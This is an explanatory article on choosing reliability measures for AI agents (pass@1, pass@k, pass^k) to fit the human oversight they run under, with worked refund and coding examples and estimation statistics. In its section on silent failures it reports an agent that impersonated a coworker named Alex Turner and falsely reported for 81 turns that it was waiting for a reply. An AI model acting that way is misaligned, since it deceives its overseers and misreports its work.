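# Choosing reliability measures for AI agents to match the human oversight they will run under

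## Repeated runs, two success measures and what happens to the output

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal by taking actions as well as writing text. It can look up an order, edit a file, search the web or send a payment, then use the result to choose its next step. Companies use agents to repair software, answer customers and process paperwork. Before a company puts an agent to work, somebody usually tests it and records the share of tasks it got right.

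The same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so testers run each task several times and combine the outcomes into one result. They can count a task as solved if any run succeeded, or only if every run did. These two counts can differ greatly for the same agent, and a decision to deploy it may depend on which one the decision-maker sees.

### Agents, tasks and trials

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary, describes an agent as a loop. Software around the model assembles a context from the user's request, the conversation so far, retrieved documents and a list of available tools. The model writes an output, which the software turns into an action, such as a database query. An outside system carries out the action and returns a result, which is added to the context. The loop repeats until the agent ends it.

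Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sets out the vocabulary of testing, which is fairly settled. A task is a single test with defined inputs and a criterion for success. A trial is one complete run of the agent on a task. A grader is the logic that scores the trial, here as success or failure. Good graders check the state of the world after the run instead of relying on what the agent reports. A booking agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the trial succeeds only if the reservation exists in the airline's database.

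"Harness" has two meanings. The evaluation harness is the infrastructure that runs the trials, records them and adds up the grades. The agent harness, or scaffold, is the software around the model that makes it an agent. A score always belongs to the model and agent harness together, so changing the agent harness after the test means deploying a different agent from the one tested. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the coding model Devstral-2 in two agent harnesses on the same 500 software problems, and it solved 63.5% of them in one and 34.9% in the other.

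### Why the same agent gives different results

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. A component called the decoder then picks one token, usually by drawing at random according to those probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example of a support agent with four possible next moves: look up the order (64%), escalate the case (20%), ask a clarifying question (14%) or deny the request (2%). Over many runs, more than a third will start with a move other than the most likely one.

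A setting called temperature controls how likely the model is to draw lower-scoring tokens. In this example, the chance of drawing the order lookup rises to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 45% at 2. At zero, the decoder always takes the top-scoring token, so one would expect identical runs.

In practice that expectation fails because computers round numbers, so the order of operations can slightly change a result. If a machine adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts first, it gets 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The resulting difference usually has no effect on the output. But when the two most likely tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different word.

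In the 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers at the AI lab Thinking Machines sent a large open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the computation so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten computation is slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for a job on a smaller model. As of November 2026 the problem persists, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports it in both production systems and offline tests.

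A flipped token may change only the phrasing of a chatbot's reply, but it can change what an agent does. Bjarnason and colleagues follow two runs of one model at temperature zero on the same bug in Django, a web framework. The runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then the agent planned to "search for the Paginator class" in one run and to "check the Django source code" in the other. In the first run, it looked inside a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

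The same researchers collected 60,000 runs, covering twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature with ten passes each through the 500 problems. Within each combination, the success rates of the best and worst passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not narrow that spread, and for one agent it also cut the success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. A team that sets the temperature to zero for consistency may therefore solve fewer problems and gain little consistency.

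Conditions outside the model also vary. A database row changes, a web service times out, or a customer words the same complaint differently. Hydari and Iqbal point out that no model setting holds these fixed, so even a perfectly repeatable model would not make a repeatable agent. Repeatability would not be enough by itself either, since an agent can consistently send the wrong refund.

### One success or all of them

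Three measures summarise repeated trials. Pass@1 is the share of trials that succeed, averaged over tasks. Pass@k (read "pass at k"), also called best-of-k, is the probability that at least one of k trials on the same task succeeds. Pass^k ("pass hat k") is the probability that all k trials on the same task succeed.

For a single task the formulas are short. Suppose the agent succeeds with a fixed probability p, and suppose the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. Then:

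- pass@1 = p
- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

One trial fails with probability 1 − p, so all k trials fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. All k succeed with probability p^k.

Take p = 0.75 and k = 3. The chance of three failures in a row is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6%, so pass@3 is about 98%. The chance of three successes is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, so pass^3 is about 42%. Nothing about the agent differs between the two figures. More trials drive them further apart:

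| Trials (k) | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 98% | 42% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 24% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 6% |

An agent needs to succeed on only about 21% of single tries to score 90% on pass@10, but on about 99% to score 90% on pass^10. A reported score of "90% over ten trials" could therefore describe an agent that usually fails or one that almost never does.

The formulas apply to a single task, so testers have to calculate the results for each task in a test and then average them. This matters because two agents with the same pass@1 of 75% can differ on the other measures. If one is always right on three quarters of the tasks and always wrong on the rest, its pass@3 and pass^3 are both 75%. If the other is right three times in four on every task, its pass@3 is 98% and its pass^3 is 42%. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a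 response to draft guidance on AI testing from the US standards agency, points out that operators can address failures on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks but cannot target failures that occur on different tasks each run. Most agents are somewhere in between. For example, a hypothetical refund agent might always be right on 60% of its tasks and unreliable on the rest.

### Where the two measures came from

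Pass@k comes from code generation. Kulal and colleagues used a version of it in 2019, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made it standard. The paper introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, and a test set of 164 hand-written programming problems. Each problem came with unit tests, short programs that run the code and compare its output with the right answer. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. With 100 attempts at each, when one passing program was enough, it solved 70.2%.

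Counting that way made sense because tests were available, and a programmer who can run them can easily discard 99 bad programs and keep the good one. Pass@k therefore measures the model together with a very good way of choosing. Chen and colleagues describe it as the best of k samples chosen by an "oracle" that already knows the tests, and they note that someone using the model for autocomplete has no such oracle. Codex-S, a further-trained version of the model, solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt and 77.5% when unit tests chose among 100. With the choice based on the model's highest average token probability instead, it solved 44.5%. Without the tests, the gain over a single attempt fell from about 40 percentage points to about 7.

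Three years later, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for testing customer service agents. In the test, a language model plays the customer, and the agent has to help using a shop's or an airline's database tools while following a written policy. The grader checks that the database ends in the only correct state and that the agent told the customer what they needed to know. A real customer gets one conversation and cannot pick the best of eight, so pass^k measures the chance that the agent gets the same request right in all k attempts.

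The mid-2024 results were discouraging. The best agent, built on OpenAI's gpt-4o, succeeded in about 61% of single trials on the retail tasks and 35% on the airline tasks, and its pass^8 in retail was below 25%. If every retail task had carried the same 61% chance of success, the agent would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2% of the time. The measured figure was higher because some tasks were much easier than others. The agent ran at temperature zero and the simulated customer at one, so a good part of the variation came from customers wording the same request differently. An agent in service will meet that kind of variation every day but will rarely see an identical task eight times, so the eight trials are best read as a stand-in for many customers who want the same thing.

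Those scores are now out of date, but recent models still show a gap between the two measures. On *E-Bench* (2026), a July 2026 test of agents that change live product data over several steps, the top model, Kimi-K3, reached 87.6% on pass@3 and 58.8% on pass^3. GPT-5.5 reached 83.0% and 57.6%. Kimi-K3 therefore leads by 4.6 points on pass@3 but only 1.2 on pass^3, so the choice of measure can affect which model a buyer prefers as well as how good any model looks. *CHI-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long healthcare workflows, argues that pass^3 is the meaningful figure in practice because every individual case has to succeed.

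### What happens to the output

The two fields chose different measures because they handled the agent's output differently. Three arrangements cover most of what organisations do with that output.

With human review, a person checks the result before it takes effect. For example, an agent drafts replies to complaints, and an employee reads each draft and then sends, corrects or discards it. A wrong draft reaches the customer only if the employee misses the mistake.

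Resampling with a checker means running the agent more than once and keeping an attempt that passes an automatic test. This test, the checker (often called a "verifier" in research papers), may be a set of unit tests or a second model acting as judge. For example, a coding agent might write five fixes for the same bug overnight, and the system keeps one that passes. Codex came from this setting. Resampling works as well as the checker does, and a wrong output that the checker accepts is called a false acceptance.

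In autonomous execution, the agent's action takes effect with nobody checking it first. For example, a customer asks for a refund, and the agent approves it and sends the money. There is only one trial, so the customer gets whatever result it produces.

The same agent, with the same test results, could let far more mistakes reach the outside world under one of these arrangements than under another. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying agents in companies, therefore separates the agent's performance from the reliability of the deployed system, which also depends on when people step in and how effective they are. The Princeton researchers ask anyone reporting a test result to state whether the agent will work with a human in the loop or on its own, because 90% accuracy may be adequate with a human in the loop but too low without one.

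That advice is sound, but it leaves open which figure to report. Someone deciding whether to deploy the agent in the worked example has three correct figures for it, 75%, 98% and 42%, and still needs to know which one to base the decision on.

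## Describing the oversight and choosing the measure

Choosing the right reliability measure starts with a written description of who or what can stop, correct or replace an agent's output before it takes effect, and how well they can do so.

The examples from here on use an invented refund agent. It is always right on 60% of its tasks, right 7 times in 10 on another 30%, and right 1 time in 10 on the last 10%. Its pass@1 is 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.7 + 0.10 × 0.1, or 82%. With five trials per task, its pass@5 is 94% and its pass^5 is 65%.

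### Six questions to answer in writing

Here are the questions, with answers for two ways of deploying the refund agent.

| Question | An employee approves each refund | The agent pays at once |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the output before it takes effect? | One employee | Nobody |
| What can they do with it? | Approve, correct or reject it | Nothing |
| What evidence do they have? | The order record and the refund policy | None |
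| Can anyone undo the action? | Yes, until the employee approves it | Only by asking the customer for the money back |
| How many attempts are there, and who controls them? | One, or more if the employee asks | One per request, but the customer can ask again |
| Is a failure visible or silent? | The employee has the wrong draft on screen | A refused customer complains, an overpaid one may not |

"A human is in the loop" is too vague to establish who sees the output. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, distinguishes four levels of involvement. A person may approve every action, approve significant steps such as any payment, approve only critical steps such as payments above a set amount, or watch and audit afterwards. At the last level, a company could truthfully report that a human oversees the agent even though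 nobody stops an error before it takes effect.

What the reviewer can do also matters. *READY or Not* lists approval, clarification, correction, retry, escalation and takeover among the possible interventions. An employee who can only reject a wrong refund prevents the error but leaves the customer without a refund, while one who can correct it also gets the customer the right one.

Reviewers can catch only the errors that the information available to them reveals. An employee who reads only the agent's summary, "refund approved under the 30-day rule", will not discover that the order is 45 days old. What checking requires also depends on the field of work. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, contrast software, where a program can check the output, with law, where checking takes a qualified practitioner.

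A full record of the run often helps. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs. Because the sample includes no successful runs, the study cannot show how many false alarms a reviewer reading the same records would raise.

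Whether anyone can undo an action depends largely on where the agent acts. IMDA separates sandboxes (closed environments that cannot affect any other system) from internal and external systems, and reading data from changing it. The same distinctions determine whether an action is safe to retry. Generating another draft costs a few cents, but retrying a payment may pay the customer twice. Ordinary software prevents this by attaching a key to each request so that the receiving system can recognise duplicates. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent writes its request afresh each time, so the old key may not match. They also warn that an agent restored to an earlier state can repeat payments it has already made.

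It also matters who decides to try again. Retries by the system give the agent more chances to answer correctly, whereas a customer who keeps asking after a correct refusal gives it more chances to make a mistake.

Silent failures are the hardest to count. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A company that counts only crashes and complaints will miss failures like this one.

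### Released errors

The answers feed into one expression:

released errors = P(output is wrong) × P(nobody stops it, given that it is wrong)

The probability of releasing a wrong output is the probability that the agent produces one multiplied by the probability that nobody stops it. For a single attempt, the first probability is 1 − pass@1, which is 18% for the refund agent. With a human reviewer, the second is 1 minus the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer stops. If employees catch 80% of the wrong refunds, the company issues a wrong refund in 18% × 20%, or 3.6%, of cases. If they catch half, the figure is 9%, and if nobody checks, it is 18%.

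A more accurate agent does not always reduce released errors. Suppose the company buys one that is wrong only 9% of the time, and employees check its work less carefully, catching half the errors instead of 80%. Released errors then rise from 3.6% to 4.5%.

The catch rate covers only the drafts the agent gets wrong, a condition that is easy to overlook. A reviewer's overall accuracy cannot stand in for it, because an employee who approves everything makes the right decision on 82% of the refund agent's drafts and catches no errors. IMDA recommends monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. The override records can at least give an upper limit on the catch rate. If employees override 2% of drafts while the agent is wrong on 18%, they are stopping at most one error in nine.

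### Where pass@k and pass^k fit

Suppose the refund agent makes five attempts at each request in a sandbox, and a perfect chooser reviews them. On 94% of requests, at least one attempt is right, and the chooser sends a correct one. On the other 6%, all five are wrong, so the chooser rejects them and passes the request to an employee. The chooser releases no errors, and the 94% is the share of requests that the agent can finish without an employee.

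Pass@k therefore measures how much work gets done. It suits a deployment decision only if extra attempts are free and harmless and the chooser always recognises a right answer. If the system has to send something every time, the 6% are sent out as errors. If the chooser cannot tell right answers from wrong ones and picks at random, the share of right refunds falls back to 82%, however many attempts the agent makes.

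Without the chooser, the agent pays at once and every wrong output takes effect, so released errors are 18%. A company that can find and correct 18 wrong refunds in every 100 needs no other figure. Pass^k is the right measure when the same kind of task recurs, nobody can recognise a wrong output, and a single failure in the series is unacceptable. The refund agent succeeds on all five of five repetitions for 65% of its tasks. As k grows, its pass^k falls towards 60%, the share of tasks on which it never fails.

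The k in pass^k counts repetitions of the same task, which are easy to confuse with a run of different customers. The refund agent's chance of serving five randomly chosen customers correctly is 0.82^5, or 37%, well below its pass^5 of 65%. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents on simulated users, shows how far off a figure for a run of users can be. It gives an agent that succeeded in 8 of 10 trials a 2.2% chance of satisfying eight users in a row. At a steady 80% success rate, that chance is about 17%. The 2.2% is the chance that eight different trials picked from the ten recorded include neither failure.

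Most deployments fall between these extremes, with some recognition of errors and some tolerance for them.

| Oversight regime | Harmful event | Measure that should decide |
|---|---|---|
| A person chooses among k drafts and reliably recognises a right one | No draft is right | pass@k |
| A checker chooses among k attempts | The checker accepts a wrong output | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong |
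| A person reviews every result | The reviewer misses a wrong output | (1 − pass@1) × (1 − catch rate) |
| Only selected cases go to a person | A wrong output skips review or gets through it | Released errors over all cases, with the share that people review |
| Autonomous execution, some errors tolerable | One wrong action | 1 − pass@1, times the number of cases |
| Autonomous execution, no failure tolerable | Any wrong action in k uses of the same task | pass^k |
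| An attacker can keep trying | One of k attempts gets a wrong action | 1 − pass^k on the attacked task |

All of these measures count errors equally, so a refund that is $5 too high counts the same as one that is $5,000 too high. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) keeps the severity of harm out of its overall reliability score because an average would hide rare but catastrophic failures. A company can likewise set a separate limit for large refunds.

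### How often the protection has to work

A per-case error rate also doesn't account for volume. At 3.6%, a shop with 50 refund requests a month sends about two wrong refunds, and one with 5,000 sends 180. If the larger shop can correct only 20 a month, its rate of released errors can't exceed 0.4%, and its employees would have to catch about 98% of the agent's mistakes.

Safety engineers have long chosen a failure measure according to how often a safety function has to act. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) describes the rule under IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. If the function has to act at most once a year, engineers use the probability that it fails when needed. If it has to act more often or continuously, they use the number of dangerous failures per hour.

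Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that an emergency shutdown system is idle most of the time. A fault in it does no harm until there is an emergency, so engineers want to know how likely it is to be broken at that moment. The system that controls a railway switch, however, works all day, and any dangerous failure may lead straight to an accident, so engineers want to know how often it fails.

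For functions that act on demand, the two quantities are linked. *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) calculates the rate of hazardous events as the demand rate times the probability of failure on demand. The released-error expression has the same form, with a wrong output as the demand and the reviewer as the safety function. The paper's example is a valve that must open when gas pressure gets too high, with a mechanical device as backup. The acceptable rate is one hazardous event in 10,000 years. With two demands a year, the valve may fail on 5 in 1,000 demands, but with twenty a year it may fail on only 5 in 10,000.

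Engineers regularly test equipment that seldom has to act, because otherwise nobody would notice a fault until an emergency. Similarly, an employee who checks a very accurate agent has so few errors to catch that a lapse in attention can go unnoticed for months. Adding known errors to the review queue would test whether the employee still catches them.

The standard supports fitting the measure to the conditions of use, but it offers no threshold that an agent's owner could copy. Lundteigen and Rausand question why the line between low and high demand falls at one demand a year. Lundteigen and colleagues note that IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, allows either measure for high-demand functions without explaining how to choose. The definitions are also changing. An older definition from the IEC, which publishes the standards, puts high and continuous demand in one class,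 while a draft revision (IEC, 2025) lists them separately.

### A coding agent, stage by stage

Many deployments combine several regimes. For example, suppose a coding agent gets 100 bug reports. It makes up to five attempts at each, automatic tests select one, a developer reviews it, and the project merges it into the main code. The counts below are invented.

The attempts take place in a separate copy of the code, where a failed attempt wastes only computing time. Suppose at least one of the five attempts passes the tests for 80 of the 100 bugs. The pass@5 is then 80%, which is the right figure for deciding whether five attempts are worth paying for. However, it counts any fix that passes the tests as a success, and a wrong fix can pass them.

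Suppose 30 of the 80 fixes are wrong. The measure for this stage is the share of accepted fixes that are wrong, here 37.5%, and it would be the released-error rate if the project merged whatever passed. The real share can be hard to establish. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 changes by AI agents and would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had merged. Some of the rejections were for poor style, so the share of fixes that did not work was lower than half. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback.

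At the review stage, the number of released errors depends on the catch rate, the share of wrong fixes that the developer stops. If the developer stops 20 of the 30 wrong fixes and no right ones, the project merges 60 changes, of which 10 are wrong. Released errors are then 10% of bug reports or 17% of merged changes, and anyone reporting an error rate has to specify which. This assumes that the developer reviews the changes. *Who Finishes the Job* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of pull requests (proposed changes) by coding agents have no record of human review. Somebody may have read some of those changes without recording it, but a team should check its own records before assuming a catch rate above zero.

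Whether a change was merged is a poor measure of whether it is correct. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes in which agents had tried to make software faster, and found that nine brought no significant gain or made it slower. Some teams instead count reverts, cases where a project later removes a change. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five coding agents with human developers and found that projects reverted 6.1% of changes by OpenAI's Codex, about half the human rate. That is encouraging, but a revert happens only after somebody notices a problem, so a change that was supposed to speed up a program and had no effect may stay there for years.

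### The dispute over the governing measure

El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, recommend pass@k where a person can select the best of several outputs, and pass^k where no human is in the loop. Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026), in *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, want pass^k for any agent in production. They call pass@k "dangerously misleading" for such agents, because users expect them to work reliably on the first attempt "without supervision". They are right about pass@k where nobody can discard the bad attempts, but many agents in production are supervised, and success on the first attempt is pass@1. Their evidence is also thin, because the gap they present as a test result, 97% on pass@3 against 34% on pass^3, is what the formulas give for any agent that succeeds 70% of the time on every task. El Filali and Bedar use the same numbers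 as a worked example.

Anthropic bases the choice on the product's needs. It recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k where users need consistency, and notes that coding teams often care most about pass@1. This advice is more flexible, but a product team could follow it without learning how many errors its reviewers miss.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton argue that requirements should rise with autonomy, because a person who reviews an assistant's work can make up for its failures. They add that consistency is not always desirable, since a brainstorming tool should not give the same ideas every time. The weak point in the argument about autonomy is its assumption that review works. If an assistant is right 90% of the time and the reviewer catches half its errors, 5% of its outputs are still wrong after review, compared with 4% for an unreviewed agent that is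 right 96% of the time.

*READY or Not*, a paper from Scale AI, criticizes pass^k for ignoring human oversight and operating cost, and measures the agent and its reviewers as one system. This approach is the best match for a deployment decision because it counts what reaches the customer. Its weakness is that, unlike pass@1 and pass^k, the result depends on how well the reviewers perform, and a company that has never measured this has to guess. Such a company should report the agent's own figures next to the combined one and assume a catch rate of zero until it has evidence for a higher one. For the refund agent, that means planning for 18 wrong refunds in every 100.

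## Running the trials and estimating the measures

The refund agent's 82%, 94% and 65% are exact because the example states its true success rates. A company testing a real agent has to estimate the measures from counts, such as 8 successes in 10 trials on one task. One set of trials is enough to estimate all three, but it is easy to calculate them wrongly and even easier to overstate how certain they are.

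### From counts to estimates

Suppose the agent runs n times on a task and succeeds c times. The estimates for that task are:

- pass@1 = c / n
- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k trials from the n recorded ones, ignoring order. If c of the n trials succeeded, C(c, k) counts the picks that contain only successes, and C(n − c, k) counts those that contain only failures. Pass^k is the share of picks in which every trial succeeded, and pass@k is the share with at least one success. With 8 successes in 10 trials and k = 5, 56 of the 252 possible picks contain only successes, so pass^5 is 22%. Since only two trials failed, every pick of five includes a success, and pass@5 is 100%. The tester calculates both measures for each task and averages each one across tasks.

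The n in these formulas has to count complete runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes a mistake in which the tester enters the number of unit tests as n and the number passed as c. A program that passes 4 of its 10 tests then scores 97.6% on pass@5, and one that passes 2 of 5 scores 100%. Both figures are meaningless because each agent made only one attempt, which failed most of its tests.

A more common mistake is to treat c/n as the true success rate and raise it to the power of k. For 8 successes in 10 and k = 8, this shortcut gives 16.8%, while the formula gives 2.2% (one of 45 possible picks). The shortcut's answer looks more sensible, and if the agent's true success rate on the task is 80%, it is exactly right. But the tester doesn't know the true rate, and an agent with an 80% success rate will often succeed more or less than 8 times in 10. Here is what each method gives for such an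 agent, whose true pass^8 is 16.8%:

| Successes in 10 trials | How often this happens | Formula | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 27% | 20% | 43% |
| 8 | 30% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 or fewer | 32% | 0% | 5.8% or less |
| Average over many tests | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

The formula's estimate is wrong in every row, but the errors cancel out, so statisticians call the formula unbiased. The shortcut is biased upwards, because a lucky 9 or 10 raises its result by more than an unlucky 6 or 7 lowers it. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in the Microsoft paper *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that the shortcut amounts to picking trials with replacement. One lucky run can then count as several independent successes.

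The tutorial *Statistics for AI/ML, Part 4* (2025) explains that the matching shortcut for pass@k underestimates it. With 1 success in 10 trials and k = 5, the formula gives 50% and the shortcut gives 41%. Using the shortcut for both measures therefore understates the gap between them and makes the agent look more consistent than it is.

Some published results seem to use the shortcut. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 customer service and office tasks, with 20 trials per task. They report that Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of single trials and scored 89.35% on pass@20 and 10.93% on pass^20. If 10.93% were the share of tasks the model completed in all 20 trials, it would equal a whole number of tasks, but 10.93% of 507 is 55.4. The shortcut would explain the fraction, since it gives a task with 19 successes in 20 a score of 36% instead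 of zero. If the paper did use it, the model is less consistent than reported.

### Noise when k is close to n

The formula is right on average, but an estimate from a single test can be far off. With k = 8 and n = 10, the formula can give a task only 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. When k equals n, it can give only 0% or 100%. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, defines its measures with k equal to n, so a task passes only if every recorded trial did.

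One extra success in 16 trials can more than double an estimate of pass^8. *AgentWorld* ran a customer support agent 16 times on a refund eligibility check with each of several simulated personalities. The agent succeeded 14 or 15 times, depending on the personality, which gives a pass^8 of 23% or 50%.

The usual measure of noise is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For a task with an 80% success rate, the true pass^5 is 33%. The standard error of its estimate is 47 percentage points with five trials, 29 with ten and 19 with twenty. Averaging over 100 such tasks divides these figures by ten.

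Hariri, Samandar and colleagues argue in *Don’t Pass@k* that pass@k rankings are unstable when there are few trials. They propose replacing pass@k with an estimate of each model's underlying success rate and a range of plausible values. That makes sense for ranking models, but a company whose system will make five attempts and keep one still needs pass@5, and should report a range with it.

### How the spread of difficulty changes the result

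Agents with the same pass@1 differ more as k increases. The table compares the refund agent with two agents that succeed in 80% of trials.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time on every task | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| Always right on 80% of tasks, always wrong on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Refund agent | 82% | 94% | 65% |

The refund agent's pass@5 and pass^5 come from applying the formulas to each of its three groups of tasks and weighting the results by the size of the group:

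- pass@5 = 0.60 × 1 + 0.30 × (1 − 0.3^5) + 0.10 × (1 − 0.9^5) = 0.94
- pass^5 = 0.60 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.7^5 + 0.10 × 0.1^5 = 0.65

A tester who calculated from the average of 82% would get a pass@5 of 99.98% and a pass^5 of 37%. The company would expect five attempts to solve nearly every task, when they actually leave 6% unsolved. It would also think the agent much less consistent than it is.

Real agents show the same pattern. On their 500 software problems, Bjarnason and colleagues report that DeepSWE-preview, run in one harness, scored 34.4% on pass@1, 52.9% on pass@5 and 15.5% on pass^5. If the agent had a 34.4% chance of solving each problem, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 0.5%. Much of its failure is concentrated on problems it seldom or never solves, where extra attempts help little. Devstral-2, a stronger model in a different harness, scored 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1% on the same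 measures.

Five successes in five trials do not prove that a task is safe. Of the refund agent's tasks that pass all five trials, about 8% are tasks it gets right only 7 times in 10. A team that selects reliable tasks this way needs fresh cases to find out how often the agent fails on them.

### Resetting between trials

The formulas assume independent trials, so the testing software has to keep one trial from affecting another. Suppose the refund agent pays a customer $40 in one trial and nobody restores the order database. In the next trial, the agent finds that the order has already been refunded and correctly declines to pay again. The grader checks for a $40 refund and records a failure. Leftover data can also help the agent, for example if it wrote the right answer in the customer's file during an earlier trial. Li and colleagues restore the original database and open a separate tool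 session before every attempt, so that no two attempts share records, stored results or side effects.

Starting every trial from exactly the same point creates a different problem. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, a paper from Meta, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks and keystrokes of a leading model's successful runs on OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use. They then replayed the recordings with a small script that never reads the screen. The script succeeded on 71.1% of the tasks and the model on 70.6%. On the researchers' own test, which varies the data, appearance and opening screen, the model scored 45.7% and the script 6.9%.

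The paper also proves that, in a fully predictable environment, a script built from k recorded runs has an expected success rate equal to the model's pass@k. A high pass@k in such an environment may therefore reflect one lucky sequence of clicks that works only from that starting screen. For the refund agent, a good test would restore a clean database before each trial but vary the details that differ among real customers, such as the wording of the complaint and the other items in the order.

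### Repeated runs are not new cases

If a company runs an agent 50 times on each of 20 tasks, the 1,000 results show how the agent does on those 20 tasks, but not how it would do on requests left out of the test.

Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of uncertainty. If M tasks are a random sample of the agent's work and each gets n trials, the variance of the average success rate (its standard error squared) is:

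variance = (spread between tasks) / M + (run-to-run noise within tasks) / (M × n)

Running more trials per task reduces only the part of the standard error that comes from run-to-run noise. The researchers illustrated this by simulating 20 tasks, each with a random success rate between 0 and 100%, and running each task 20 times. The average success rate was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave the same average but a standard error of 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure. As they added runs, the incorrect standard error kept shrinking, while the correct one still reflected that there were only 20 tasks.

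Applied to the refund agent, the formula shows how best to spend 1,000 trials. The same approach works for pass^5.

| How the 1,000 trials are divided | Standard error of pass@1 | Standard error of pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks, 1 trial each | 1.2 points | No estimate possible |
| 200 tasks, 5 trials each | 2.1 points | 3.4 points |
| 100 tasks, 10 trials each | 2.9 points | 4.5 points |
| 50 tasks, 20 trials each | 4.0 points | 6.2 points |

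Pass^5 needs at least five trials per task, and five is also the best number here. With only five trials, each task's result is very rough, but the errors average out over 200 tasks. A company that can easily collect more requests should therefore choose k based on how the agent will be used, run each task k times, and spend the rest of its budget on new tasks.

Running more trials per task makes sense when there are few tasks or the team wants to know which tasks are unreliable. *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests agents that program inside a game engine, runs each task 16 times for k = 5. For a single task, D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a range for the success rate that remains usable with few trials. If an agent succeeds in all five of five trials, the standard textbook interval has zero width at 100%, while the 95% Wilson interval runs from 57% to 100%.

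The same reasoning applies to the 60,000 coding runs. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% on the 500 problems, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between passes, so the average of ten passes has a standard error of about 0.35 points. If the problems were a random sample from a larger pool, the formula implies that the choice of problems would add a standard error of about 1.9 points, which more reruns would not reduce. The ten-pass average is therefore a precise estimate for those 500 problems but a much rougher one for other software work.

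A tester can get a confidence interval by resampling tasks, which is called the bootstrap. For a test of 200 tasks, a program draws 200 at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the trials of every task it draws. Drawing individual trials instead would repeat the mistake of counting 400 runs as 400 tasks. The program then calculates the measure, repeats these steps several thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Li and colleagues do this with their 507 tasks, keeping the 20 trials of each task together.

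Tasks may also resemble one another. D'Oro and colleagues point out that tasks in the same app share menus and steps, so an agent that struggles with one will probably struggle with others. Forty refund requests about one recalled kettle add much less information than 40 unrelated requests. The tester can treat the kettle requests as one group and draw whole groups. None of this corrects for differences between the test requests and the live ones. If the company leaves out its angriest customers, the estimate will be wrong but the interval will be just as narrow.

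### Comparing two agents

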